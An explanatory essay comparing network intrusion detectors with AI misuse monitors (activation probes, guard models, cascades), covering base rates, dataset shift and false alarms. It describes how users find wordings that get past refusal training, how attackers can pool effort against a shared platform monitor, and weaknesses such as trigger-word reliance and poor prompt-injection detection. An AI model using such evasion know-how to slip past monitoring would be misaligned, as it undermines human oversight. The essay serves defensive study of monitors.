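# Why intrusion detectors fail on new networks, and whether AI misuse monitors share the problem

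## How network intrusion detectors and AI misuse monitors work

An intrusion detection system is software that watches a computer network for signs of attack, from inside the network as well as outside it. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (2022) traces these systems to an early realisation among security researchers that full, provable protection of a network is not achievable in practice. NIST (2007), the US standards agency, described these systems as essential to the security of nearly every organisation.

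A misuse monitor does a similar job for a deployed AI system. It is a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that reads what users send to a chatbot or an AI agent, and often the system's output, and flags harmful use, such as getting help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. AI companies already train their models to refuse such requests, but Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that this training is brittle, because people keep finding wordings that get past it. This is why companies also use a separate monitor.

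A detector's site is the network or AI platform it runs on. In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning, so successful in other fields, was rarely used to detect intrusions on real networks. Whether AI misuse monitors face the same obstacles depends first on how similar the two kinds of detector are.

### From packets to an alarm

Suppose a machine on the internet tries to log in to a university's server. The two machines exchange packets, small blocks of data. Each packet has a header and a payload. The header gives the addresses of the sender and receiver and the port numbers that identify the program at each end, and the payload carries the content. A sensor at the edge of the university's network receives a copy of every packet. Encryption hides much of the payload, so many detectors work from the headers alone.

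Software then groups the packets from each connection into a flow record, a one-line summary. In this case, the record shows that the connection began at 03:12, lasted two seconds, and carried 14 packets one way and 12 the other. The software uses this record and earlier ones to compute features, the detector's numerical inputs. These might include the average packet size and the number of connections from the same address in the past minute. Here there were 40, while a student logging in from home would make one or two. The detector turns the features into a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a set threshold. A human analyst picks the alarm out of a queue, looks up what the server is for and who uses it, reads its login records, and then blocks the address, calls the server's owner or closes the alarm as harmless.

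Signature detection, the oldest way of deciding when to raise an alarm, matches traffic against descriptions of known attacks, such as a string of bytes that a particular worm always sends. The analyst can see at once which attack a rule describes, but the method misses any attack that nobody has yet described. Anomaly detection learns what normal traffic looks like and scores each new flow by how far it departs from that. It can catch new attacks, but it can also flag harmless changes, such as an astronomer starting to upload telescope data at night. A supervised classifier learns from flows labelled as attack or benign and uses whatever combination of features best separates the two groups, including accidental patterns in the training data. It also needs labelled attacks, which are scarce.

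In the older intrusion-detection literature, "misuse detection" means signature detection. A misuse monitor on an AI platform, however, is usually a supervised classifier or a language model given instructions, and "misuse" refers to the user's misuse of the AI.

### From a prompt to a refusal or a ban

Suppose a chatbot user asks for working code to break into a particular company's server. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how one current platform handles such requests. The model may refuse. If it begins to answer, classifiers monitor its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. When these resemble the pattern that precedes harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The answer then ends or resumes. OpenAI reserves this pause for higher-risk uses.

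A fast topical classifier also scans every conversation, checking only whether the content concerns cybersecurity, or biology and chemistry. Anything it flags goes to a slower "safety reasoner", a language model that determines where the answer falls in OpenAI's taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk.

Consequences can continue after the conversation ends. An account that crosses set risk thresholds may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for an access programme for vetted professionals, withdraw the most sensitive capabilities, or ban the account. The company concedes that this approach is imprecise, since defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI warned users that the checks would sometimes stop legitimate work,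 including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

Anthropic handles many flags more gently. When a request to Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 is flagged, a less capable model usually answers it instead, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable 5.1*. The user sees a notice, can edit the message and try again, and can report a mistaken block. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger them.

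One difference from the network case is already visible. The network alarm waited for an analyst, who could look things up before doing anything. On an AI platform the software typically acts within seconds and a person sees few of the cases, so a false alarm lands on the user first. (Some network systems block automatically too, but then they face the same problem.)

### Three forms of AI monitor

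A fine-tuned text classifier is a language model that developers train further on labelled examples so that it gives a harmfulness score instead of conversation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built one at Anthropic from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained it on synthetic examples, which they generated from a written "constitution" about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier judges the reply together with the prompt, because a reply in coded language can look harmless by itself.

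A guard model is a language model that judges whether text breaks a stated policy. Meta's Llama Guard 4, for example, reads a policy and answers "safe" or "unsafe". Guard models often depend on the list of harms their makers had in mind. The ones that Pramod and colleagues tested had no category for prompt injection, an attack in which an AI agent follows instructions contained in a web page or email. Instead of training a guard model, a developer can give a general-purpose model written instructions for the job. Kramár, Engels and colleagues did this with several of Google's Gemini models in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

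An activation probe is a much smaller thing, a classifier that takes the monitored model's own activations as its features. At a chosen layer the model represents each token (a word or part of one) as a long list of numbers, $x_j$. The simplest probe averages these lists over the $n$ tokens of a prompt, multiplies the average by a list of learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1:

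$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b\right)$$

The probe flags the prompt if $s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. It adds little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. In an example by Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, a probe on all the model's layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion. But the probe's weights are useless on any other model. OpenAI retrains and retunes its activation classifiers for each model. A platform that runs a different model cannot reuse a probe, though it can reuse a text classifier and measure how well it performs.

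Companies combine these forms into cascades, in which a detector that needs little compute screens everything and one that needs more checks the doubtful cases. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe clears prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores and passes the rest to a language model. When it passed on about 8% of prompts, the cascade had a lower error than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. In Anthropic's cascade, a probe escalates some exchanges to the Haiku classifier, and the system averages the two scores for those exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on a month of real traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system scores traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the cascade as a whole flagged 0.05%.

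### Counting hits and false alarms

The same few measures serve for both kinds of detector. Take an invented site with 10,000 exchanges, of which 100 are misuse:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all traffic that is misuse, 100 of 10,000, or 1%. The detection rate, which machine-learning papers call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of misuse that the detector flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of *benign* traffic that it flags, 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, 80 of 179, or about 45%. More than half the alarms are therefore false even though the false-alarm rate is only 1%, and that share grows as misuse gets rarer.

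Published figures are rarely enough to fill in the whole table. The 0.05% from Anthropic's trial is the share of all traffic that was flagged, which corresponds to the 179 in 10,000 above. It doesn't show how many of the flagged exchanges were misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives detection rates of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity on a set of deliberately difficult cases. It gives no false-alarm rate alongside them, which matters because a detector that flagged everything would have a detection rate of 100%.

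Raising the threshold lowers both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so someone has to decide how to balance missed attacks against false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which the false-alarm rate on ordinary benign traffic counted ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks. Pramod and colleagues instead capped the false-alarm rate at 10% and compared how much misuse each monitor caught.

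A threshold produces the intended rate only on the kind of traffic that the developers used to set it. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

AUC (area under the curve) measures a detector's performance without setting a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means random guessing. Pramod and colleagues found that monitors judging the content of a conversation had an AUC of only 0.52 on prompt injections, while monitors judging the agent's actions reached 0.99. A detector with a high AUC can still be unusable, because AUC averages over every possible threshold and a real site can use only thresholds that produce very few false alarms.

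### How one site can differ from another

Let $x$ denote the detector's input, either the features of a flow or the text of an exchange, and let $y$ denote the true label, 1 for an attack or misuse and 0 for benign. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution of $x$ and $y$ between two sources of data. When a detector moves from site A to site B, it helps to distinguish three such changes.

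In a base-rate shift, the share of misuse $P(y)$ changes, but attacks and benign traffic each look the same as before. A public login page draws password-guessing all day at a bank but much less at a small school. A free chatbot open to anyone probably attracts more misuse than the same chatbot inside a company whose staff log in under their own names. Statisticians call a base-rate shift prior probability shift, label shift or prevalence shift, terms that *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) treats as interchangeable.

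In a policy shift, the rule for labeling a case changes. File-sharing software may be allowed in a student dormitory and forbidden at a bank, though the packets are identical. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) provides a clear AI example, in which one underlying model has two names. Requests for offensive hacking help triggered the safeguards on Fable 5, the general release, while Mythos 5 let vetted defenders make the same requests. If site B in the table permitted 30 of the 80 exchanges that the detector rightly flagged at site A, precision would fall from 45% to 28%, even with identical traffic.

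An input shift is a change in $P(x \mid y)$, in how benign traffic or misuse looks. Some offices run large backups at two in the morning, which can resemble data theft. On one AI platform people ask one-line questions, while on another they paste in thousands of lines of code. Kramár and colleagues tested this kind of difference by training on ordinary traffic from one Google product and testing on traffic from another. Their results also show that the false-alarm rate depends heavily on the mix of benign traffic. Gemini 2.5 Flash, working as a monitor from written instructions, flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14.1% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. If such questions made up 1% of a site's benign traffic, the monitor's false-alarm rate would be about 0.4%. If they made up 10%, the same monitor with the same instructions would have a rate of about 1.7%.

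The textbook categories are slightly different. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists prior probability shift, covariate shift (a change in the mix of inputs $P(x)$ while $P(y \mid x)$ stays fixed) and concept shift (a change in the relation between $x$ and $y$). Covariate shift usually appears as an input shift. Concept shift includes policy shift and some changes in how each class looks.

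It is tempting to identify the labelling rule with $P(y \mid x)$, the probability that an exchange is misuse given its text, but a change in the base rate alters that probability too. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(y=1 \mid x)}{P(y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid y=1)}{P(x \mid y=0)} \times \frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)}$$

If a request to scan a server for weaknesses is 50 times as common in misuse as in benign traffic, it has about a 34% chance of being misuse at a site where 1% of traffic is misuse, and about a 5% chance at a site where 0.1% is. Both sites apply the same rule about what counts as misuse, and would agree about any one case if they knew all the facts. The base rate of misuse matters because the detector has only the text of the request, which could come from an attacker or a hired tester. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* similarly notes that the same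 symptoms are more likely to indicate the disease during a pandemic.

A pure base-rate shift changes precision but not the detection rate or the false-alarm rate, because each of those rates concerns only one class. An input shift can change both rates, and a policy shift moves cases from one row of the table to the other. Real moves combine all three shifts. Moving a monitor from a general chatbot to a service for security professionals brings vetted customers, looser rules and far more harmless talk of break-ins, and we could not tell from a fall in precision alone which of these caused it.

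## Sommer and Paxson's argument, premise by premise

When Sommer and Paxson published *Outside the Closed World* in 2010, researchers had been building anomaly detectors for more than twenty years. In a later talk, *Beyond Detection*, Sommer (2024) showed a survey's table of dozens of them, grouped by techniques such as histograms, Bayesian networks, neural networks and clustering, and commented, "None of this really works". Most network operators had stayed with signature detection. Yet machine learning was already recommending products, reading scanned text and filtering spam for millions of people. Sommer and Paxson, who both worked on the open-source network monitor now called Zeek, wanted to know why machine learning had succeeded at those tasks but not at intrusion detection.

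Their main claim was that finding attacks differs fundamentally from those other tasks, and they gave six reasons. Anomaly detection uses a learning algorithm to find outliers, but such algorithms are better at recognising things that resemble what they have seen. Errors also do more harm. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, and a spell-checker can correct a misread letter, but every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Stefan Axelsson had already calculated that false alarms can far outnumber true ones when attacks are rare. The results are hard to interpret because the detector flags a flow as unusual, while the operator needs to know whether it matters at this site. Benign traffic varies so much that it is hard to form a stable picture of "normal". Sound evaluation is difficult, largely because realistic public data is scarce.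 Finally, attackers may change tactics to avoid being caught.

Sommer and Paxson wrote that none of the six problems makes machine learning the wrong tool for intrusion detection. They blamed its lack of success on the combination of all six. They said their argument was intuitive, and the paper supports it with comparisons between fields and their experience of running detectors on large networks, without a theorem or an experiment. A misuse monitor could therefore avoid one of the problems and still have the other five, so each has to be checked against AI platforms separately.

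### Learning only from normal traffic

The "closed world" of the title comes from a data-mining textbook by Ian Witten and Eibe Frank. A learner makes the closed-world assumption when it is given only positive examples and adopts "a standing assumption that the rest are negative". Witten and Frank thought this "not of much practical use in real-life problems", because there are few real problems "in which you can be certain that all cases are covered".

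An anomaly detector does this, with normal traffic as its one class. Developers who want to catch new attacks have little choice, because nobody has examples of attacks that haven't been seen yet. But they are then training the detector on the opposite of what it is supposed to find, and Sommer and Paxson argued that it would need a perfect model of normality to make reliable decisions.

Why perfect? They made the point in words, but the notation for benign traffic ($y=0$) and attacks ($y=1$) makes it easier to see. An anomaly detector estimates how common an input $x$ is in benign traffic and raises an alarm when the answer falls below some small number $\epsilon$:

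$$P(x \mid y=0) < \epsilon$$

A classifier that has learned from both classes compares them, and raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds some threshold $t$:

$$\frac{P(x \mid y=1)}{P(x \mid y=0)} > t$$

Suppose an office starts using a new video-calling program. Its flows look like only one in 100,000 of the benign flows in the training data, and $\epsilon$ is one in 10,000, so the anomaly detector flags every call. The classifier also uses attack data, in which such flows are even rarer, say one in ten million. The ratio is 0.01, so with $t$ at 1 the call passes. It would still pass if the estimate for benign traffic were too low by a factor of ten. The classifier only has to determine which class the call resembles more, whereas the anomaly detector needs training data that includes every harmless thing people do on the network, in roughly the right proportions. That never happens on a large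 network, where, as Sommer put it in 2024, "not yet seen" is normal.

Sommer and Paxson gave spam filtering as an example of a security problem that suits machine learning. Following a proposal by the programmer Paul Graham, developers trained filters on large collections of both spam and wanted mail. A message from a new correspondent on an unfamiliar subject gets through because it doesn't look like spam. Sommer and Paxson inferred that machine learning is probably better suited to finding variations of known attacks than to finding unknown ones, though people usually want it for the unknown ones.

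Later authors often merge this premise with the one about diverse traffic. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, describes the closed-world assumption as the reason models trained on benchmark data rarely perform well on real traffic. The two problems have different remedies. Adding labelled attacks to the training data would address the closed-world objection, but the detector could still fail at the next site because the traffic there looks different.

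Some researchers remain more hopeful about anomaly detection. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* presents it as a particularly promising approach because attacks keep changing and it needs no description of them. The disagreement is over whether a site can tolerate alarms about harmless novelty, not whether new attacks come without examples. The chapter's own example of success is Zeek finding web attacks by learning what an application's request parameters normally look like and flagging strange characters in them. Those parameters are a small, regular part of the traffic, so "normal" is much easier to define there. Sommer's 2024 talk also lists URL parameters among the few places where learned detectors work well.

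### Does the closed-world premise apply to AI monitors?

Most AI misuse monitors, like spam filters, learn from examples of what they are meant to catch. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained small probes on the activations of Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B to detect harmful prompts. They reported F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three datasets. (F1 combines precision and the detection rate into one number, and is low if either is low.) Anthropic's weapons classifier also learns from examples. The closed-world premise is therefore weak for harms that developers already know and can illustrate.

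AI misuse monitors share a bit more of the problem than the comparison with spam filters suggests, because spam filters had an advantage that the monitors lack. Spam arrives in bulk, and users label it by moving it to the junk folder. Real requests for help with a biological weapon are few, so Anthropic generates synthetic ones, and a classifier trained on those learns what the developers think such a request looks like. A classifier's task is easier because it only has to tell two classes apart, but this also lets it rely on features other than harmfulness. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that simple methods based on short sequences of words performed comparably to probes for malicious prompts. Their controlled experiments showed that the probes had learned trigger words and the way instructions are phrased, rather than whether the content was harmful.

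The premise applies fully to new kinds of misuse. In the ratio above, both probabilities are near zero for a new kind of misuse, because it resembles neither the known harms nor ordinary use. Both are also badly estimated, so their ratio tells us almost nothing and the score could land on either side of the threshold. An anomaly detector would at least flag the input as unusual. The prompt injections in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark are a partial example. The guard models had no category for them, but the monitors that did badly on them were also checking the conversation when the evidence was in the agent's actions.

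The argument is harder to apply to a language model with written instructions, which needs a description of the harm but no examples. In a 2024 talk, Sommer explained why novel attacks are hard to find: "We're limited to finding what we can describe, one way or the other." He was thinking of signatures and anomaly detectors. A policy written in ordinary English can describe far more than a string of bytes, and a phrase like "help with injuring people" covers methods that nobody has listed. But a broad description can also take in more harmless exchanges, like the cybersecurity questions that set off Kramár and colleagues' Gemini monitor.

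The most direct challenge to Sommer and Paxson comes from a monitor that deliberately makes the closed-world assumption. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) trained a detector only on acceptable prompts and had it flag anything that deviated significantly from them. The 2010 argument implies that such a detector would raise a large number of false alarms, but the 2026 paper reported state-of-the-art results on 18 benchmarks, with false-alarm rates up to 40 times lower than those of specialised safety models. It also reported that a version trained on safe English text worked in more than 14 languages.

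The most likely explanation is that the features have improved. The detectors of 2010 used packet sizes and port numbers, and a new program's traffic might not resemble that of any older program. Ganguly and colleagues represent each prompt in a "semantic space", where texts with similar meanings lie close together. A question about a programming library released yesterday therefore lies close to thousands of older questions about programming. At least for text, this weakens the claim that a detector needs a perfect model of normality.

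How much this weakens the premise depends on what "typical" means on a live platform. A benchmark's harmless prompts are a fixed collection, while real users keep finding new things to do. Misuse also isn't always unusual. On a service for security professionals, an attacker's request can look like everyone else's.

A sharper test is to set the threshold on familiar traffic and then count false alarms on harmless text of an unfamiliar kind. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) includes this measurement for detectors of unsafe prompts, with the threshold set at a 5% false-alarm rate. This is the right measurement, but 5% is very lenient, a hundred times the share of all traffic that Anthropic's cascade flagged in its trial. A detector that performs well at 5% may be useless at the false-alarm rates a large platform can tolerate.

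### Attackers who adapt

Intruders have a reason to mislead a detector, whereas nobody tries to hide letters from a text scanner and a shop's customers have little reason to mislead its recommendation system. Sommer and Paxson accepted that attackers and defenders are in an arms race, but they didn't give this premise much weight in practice. Defeating a particular learned detector takes time and expertise, and most attackers in 2010 tried whatever machines they could find and broke into the vulnerable ones, rather than pursuing a particular victim. The risk of a sophisticated attack on the detector itself was therefore small in many environments, and Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to deal with the other problems first.

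The exception is an attacker who targets a particular network. In his 2024 talk, Sommer asked why nobody had detected the 2020 SolarWinds compromise earlier. In that attack, intruders entered many organisations through one supplier's software updates. His general answer was that defenders are less likely to detect an attack when the attacker is more sophisticated.

There is little direct evidence on how often attackers target learned detectors. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners because, despite a large academic literature, so little was known about attacks on machine-learning systems outside the laboratory. In *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix* (2024), Biggio takes the threat more seriously than Sommer and Paxson did, describing attackers who constantly try to evade learned defences. He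 also notes that data collected before a detector existed cannot contain attempts to defeat it, so testers have to simulate such attempts against the system they have built.

Sommer and Paxson's reassurance rested on two facts about networks. Attackers could move on to an easier victim, and what they learned about one site's detector was of little use elsewhere. Neither fact carries over well to a large AI provider. Someone who wants a particular company's model to help with an attack has to get past that company's monitor. (They could switch to a model whose weights anyone can download, which no provider monitors, but they would be limited to what that model can do.) The same monitor also covers all the provider's users, so they can share the work of finding a weakness. An attacker who spends 200 hours finding a weakness in one network's detector has to justify that time with a single intrusion,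 but if 1,000 users of an AI platform can exploit the same discovery, the work comes to 12 minutes per user. Users also learn more from failed attempts, because they see a refusal or a notice on the screen, while a network intruder rarely sees the alarm.

An AI provider has some advantages over the defenders of a single network. Its staff can see attempts from every account, ban the accounts responsible and fix a weakness for all users at once. Many people who misuse a chatbot are also probably as unselective as the attackers of 2010, asking openly and giving up when the model refuses. Sommer and Paxson's reasoning for leaving the adversary until later still holds for these people, but not for the determined minority. That minority matters most for the gravest harms, where one success could be enough, so leaving the adversary until later is poor advice for an AI provider.

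If ten platforms reuse the same text classifier with the same threshold, a weakness that someone finds on one probably exists on the other nine. Separately trained detectors would perform worse in some ways, but they wouldn't all fail together.

### What Sommer and Paxson recommended

Much of the paper is advice to researchers who want to use machine learning anyway. They should state the threat model: what kind of environment the detector is for, how much harm a missed attack would do there, how skilled the attackers are, and how much evasion matters. The threat model for a small office will differ from the one for a military network, and a detector could suit one and be useless in the other.

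Sommer and Paxson also argued that researchers should keep a detector's scope narrow, by naming the attacks it is meant to find and then asking whether machine learning is the right way to find them. They complained that researchers often worked backwards, starting with a favorite algorithm and looking for a problem to use it on.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) gives this advice some experimental support. Campos compared models that sort traffic into many attack types with "expert" models that each look for one. On CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of simulated traffic, the general model correctly identified 0.2% of the flows in distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server from many machines. The expert caught 68.4%. However, only about half of the expert's alarms were true, and a site would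 need a set of such models. Campos tested them one at a time and did not measure how many false alarms the full set would raise.

Sommer and Paxson thought it most important to understand what the detector does. A researcher should be able to explain why it catches some attacks, why it misses others and what sets off its false alarms. Without this understanding, they thought a better score on the same data meant little, since in their experience some variation can always do slightly better in a particular setting. Wang and colleagues' finding about trigger words is the kind of insight they wanted. A high score would never have revealed it, and it gives a reason to expect trouble on a platform where harmless users use the same words.

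AI providers already follow some of the advice about keeping scope narrow, for example in OpenAI's topical checks and Anthropic's weapons classifier. A guard model that covers every harm in a long policy is closer to the broad detectors that Sommer and Paxson warned about.

### The paper's reception, and machine learning in use today

In 2020 the paper won a Test of Time award from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where it had appeared. Paxson recalled that machine learning was "still a pretty nascent technology" when they began, and hoped the paper would keep guiding its development for network defence, according to Corelight (2020), the company he and Sommer helped found. Sommer said that for anomaly detection the challenges "remain largely the same today". Avi Rubin, who chaired the award committee, praised the winning papers for correctly predicting where the field and the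 industry would go.

Researchers have largely agreed with Sommer and Paxson's diagnosis but have kept publishing the kind of results they criticised. Biggio calls their paper influential and introduces a study that found many of the same faults in a decade of work from leading security conferences. Campos lists many papers that report about 99% accuracy on public datasets. He notes that such results would make intrusion detection essentially a solved problem, but continuing break-ins show that it isn't. He says signature systems such as Snort and Suricata are still common.

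Machine learning has nevertheless reached operational networks, often in the narrow form that Sommer and Paxson recommended. Snort is the clearest case. Stultz (2024), in *Talos launching new machine learning-based exploit detection engine*, announced SnortML, a classifier that reads the parameters of a web request and estimates the probability that they contain an attack. Its developers train it on both attacks and normal requests. Stultz introduced it as an answer to unknown threats, by which he meant attacks "like those we had seen before" but aimed at different applications or parameters. Cisco's *Detecting Zero-days with SnortML* calls SnortML's targets "zero-day variants" and explains that it runs in parallel with Snort's signatures. This fits the 2010 paper's suggestion that machine learning should look for variations of known attacks.

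Cisco has added attack types to SnortML one at a time. The first was SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web request, and later additions were command injection and cross-site scripting, which also target web applications. According to Cisco's *SnortML*, the detector is on by default only in the "Maximum Detection" policy, and customers with other policies have to enable it themselves.

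Sommer and Paxson's later work follows the same pattern. *Vern Paxson, Papers* lists a 2023 paper on recognising one kind of disguised remote login with deep learning, and a 2021 paper on detecting intruders moving between machines inside a network. Corelight's *Machine learning in cybersecurity* describes models for specific behaviours, such as the channels through which malware receives instructions. It also promotes unsupervised anomaly detection for new threats, with more confidence than Sommer expressed in 2020 or 2024. The page is marketing and gives no false-alarm rates.

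A small experiment shows why sites keep using signature detectors. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) describes a system that combines a learned classifier with the signature detector Suricata. The classifier did well on its benchmark but raised almost no alarms on labelled laboratory traffic, so Suricata did most of the useful detection. The experiment included only five live sessions, too few to say much about other systems.

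Surveys report much wider use of AI in security than these examples suggest. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that 79% of respondents in security operations use AI or machine-learning tools, though only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. In the previous year's survey, such tools ranked among the lowest in satisfaction, according to Prophet Security's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025). But "AI tools" in such surveys can include both classifiers that raise alerts and chatbots that explain them to analysts. In his 2024 talk, Sommer recommends a role for AI like the chatbot's, helping analysts search for intruders, with learned detectors kept as narrow triggers that show analysts where to start looking.

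## Why most alarms are false when misuse is rare

Precision falls as misuse gets rarer, and a short calculation shows how fast. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate. Of all the traffic, a share $\pi D$ is misuse that the detector flags, and a share $(1-\pi)F$ is benign traffic that it flags. Bayes' theorem then gives the precision:

$$P(y=1 \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

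The formula is easier to use as odds, the number of true alarms for each false one:

$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{D}{F}$$

The prior odds, $\pi/(1-\pi)$, describe the site, and the ratio $D/F$ describes the detector. For the invented site with 10,000 exchanges, multiplying prior odds of 1 to 99 by a detector ratio of 80 gives odds of 80 to 99, which match the 80 true and 99 false alarms in its table.

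The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of considering the detector's ratio but ignoring the prior odds. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both healthy and sick people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

### Axelsson's calculation

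Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen computers and users. Each day it produces a million audit records, which are log entries of what users and programs do. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so the base rate of intrusive records is 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000.

Suppose a detector catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Its precision is 66%. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, precision falls to 58%. But if it still catches every intrusion and the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, and that developers should judge the false-alarm rate against the number of intrusions they expect to catch.

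He then compared this requirement with the few published tests he could find. Several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, so only one alarm in ten to one in a thousand would be true. The best signature detector in a test for DARPA, the US defence research agency, came close to meeting the requirement. Axelsson doubted that the result would hold elsewhere, because the testers had varied the attacks between training and testing but not the background traffic.

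Axelsson's numbers depend on what he counted. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, an earlier version, Axelsson (1999) explains how he grouped records into "events" of ten records each. The site has 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means one false alarm a day. The base rate is the same for events as for records only because he grouped benign and intrusive records in the same way.

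On an AI platform, the base rate and the false-alarm rate have to use the same unit, either exchanges or accounts. Suppose a million accounts send ten exchanges each, and 100 of those accounts each send one harmful request. Misuse makes up 1 in 100,000 exchanges but 1 in 10,000 accounts. Counting by account makes misuse ten times more common, but this doesn't help the detector, because a monitor that wrongly flags 0.05% of benign exchanges will flag about 0.5% of benign accounts at least once.

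Axelsson also assumed that a security officer would lose faith in a detector once about half its alarms were false. He based this on research on power stations, paper mills and ships, since nobody had tested it experimentally for intrusion detection. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) later tested the effect of false alarms on people using a detector. Participants recruited at a university, many through computing courses and mailing lists, judged simulated alarms about users who had apparently logged in from two distant cities. Half the alarms were false for one group of 25 people, and 86% for another group of 26.

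The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, but the median participant in each group escalated roughly 85% of the real attacks. Median precision, the share of escalated alarms that were real, was 80% in the group with fewer false alarms and 33% in the group with more, mostly because real attacks made up a smaller share of the alarms the latter group saw. Both groups judged about three quarters of their alarms correctly. Even if the group with more false alarms had told true alarms from false ones exactly as well as the other group, its precision would have been only about 39%.

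This counts against the idea that people give up when half the alarms are false. But the sessions lasted about an hour, so we can't infer from them how someone behaves after six months of alarms that are 98% false.

### One monitor on two platforms

In an example with illustrative figures, an AI misuse monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. It runs unchanged on two platforms, each with 10 million exchanges a day. Misuse makes up 1 in 1,000 exchanges on platform A and 1 in 100,000 on platform B. The table adds a balanced benchmark of the same size, in which half the exchanges are misuse.

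| | Misuse | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced benchmark | 5,000,000 | 4,500,000 | 2,500 | 99.9% | 0.95 |
| Platform A | 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,995 | 64% | 0.75 |
| Platform B | 100 | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 0.03 |

About two in three alarms on platform A would be real, but an analyst on platform B would go through 55 false alarms for each real one. A company that banned platform B accounts after a single alarm would mostly be banning innocent people. Nothing went wrong in training, and collecting better examples of misuse would not have prevented this. Even if the monitor caught every case of misuse, platform B's precision would rise only to 2% at the same false-alarm rate.

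For at least half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate can be no higher than roughly the base rate times the detection rate. On platform B that limit is about 1 in 110,000, which is 55 times lower than the monitor's actual rate.

Some detectors can probably meet such a standard. Anthropic (2026) made 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares an uploaded file with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Hash matching is a form of signature detection, and a harmless photograph almost never has a matching fingerprint. A machine-learning classifier for abuse images not yet known accounted for 2,018 reports.

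### Why benchmark scores do not carry over

F1 includes precision, so it also depends on the base rate. In the F1 column, the same monitor scores 0.95 on the benchmark and 0.03 on platform B. Pramod and colleagues declined to report F1 for this reason.

Most evaluations still use test sets in which attacks are common. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors of AI agents under an attacker's control. Wherever a test set included both benign cases and malicious or anomalous ones, the malicious or anomalous cases made up between 16% and 86% of it, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

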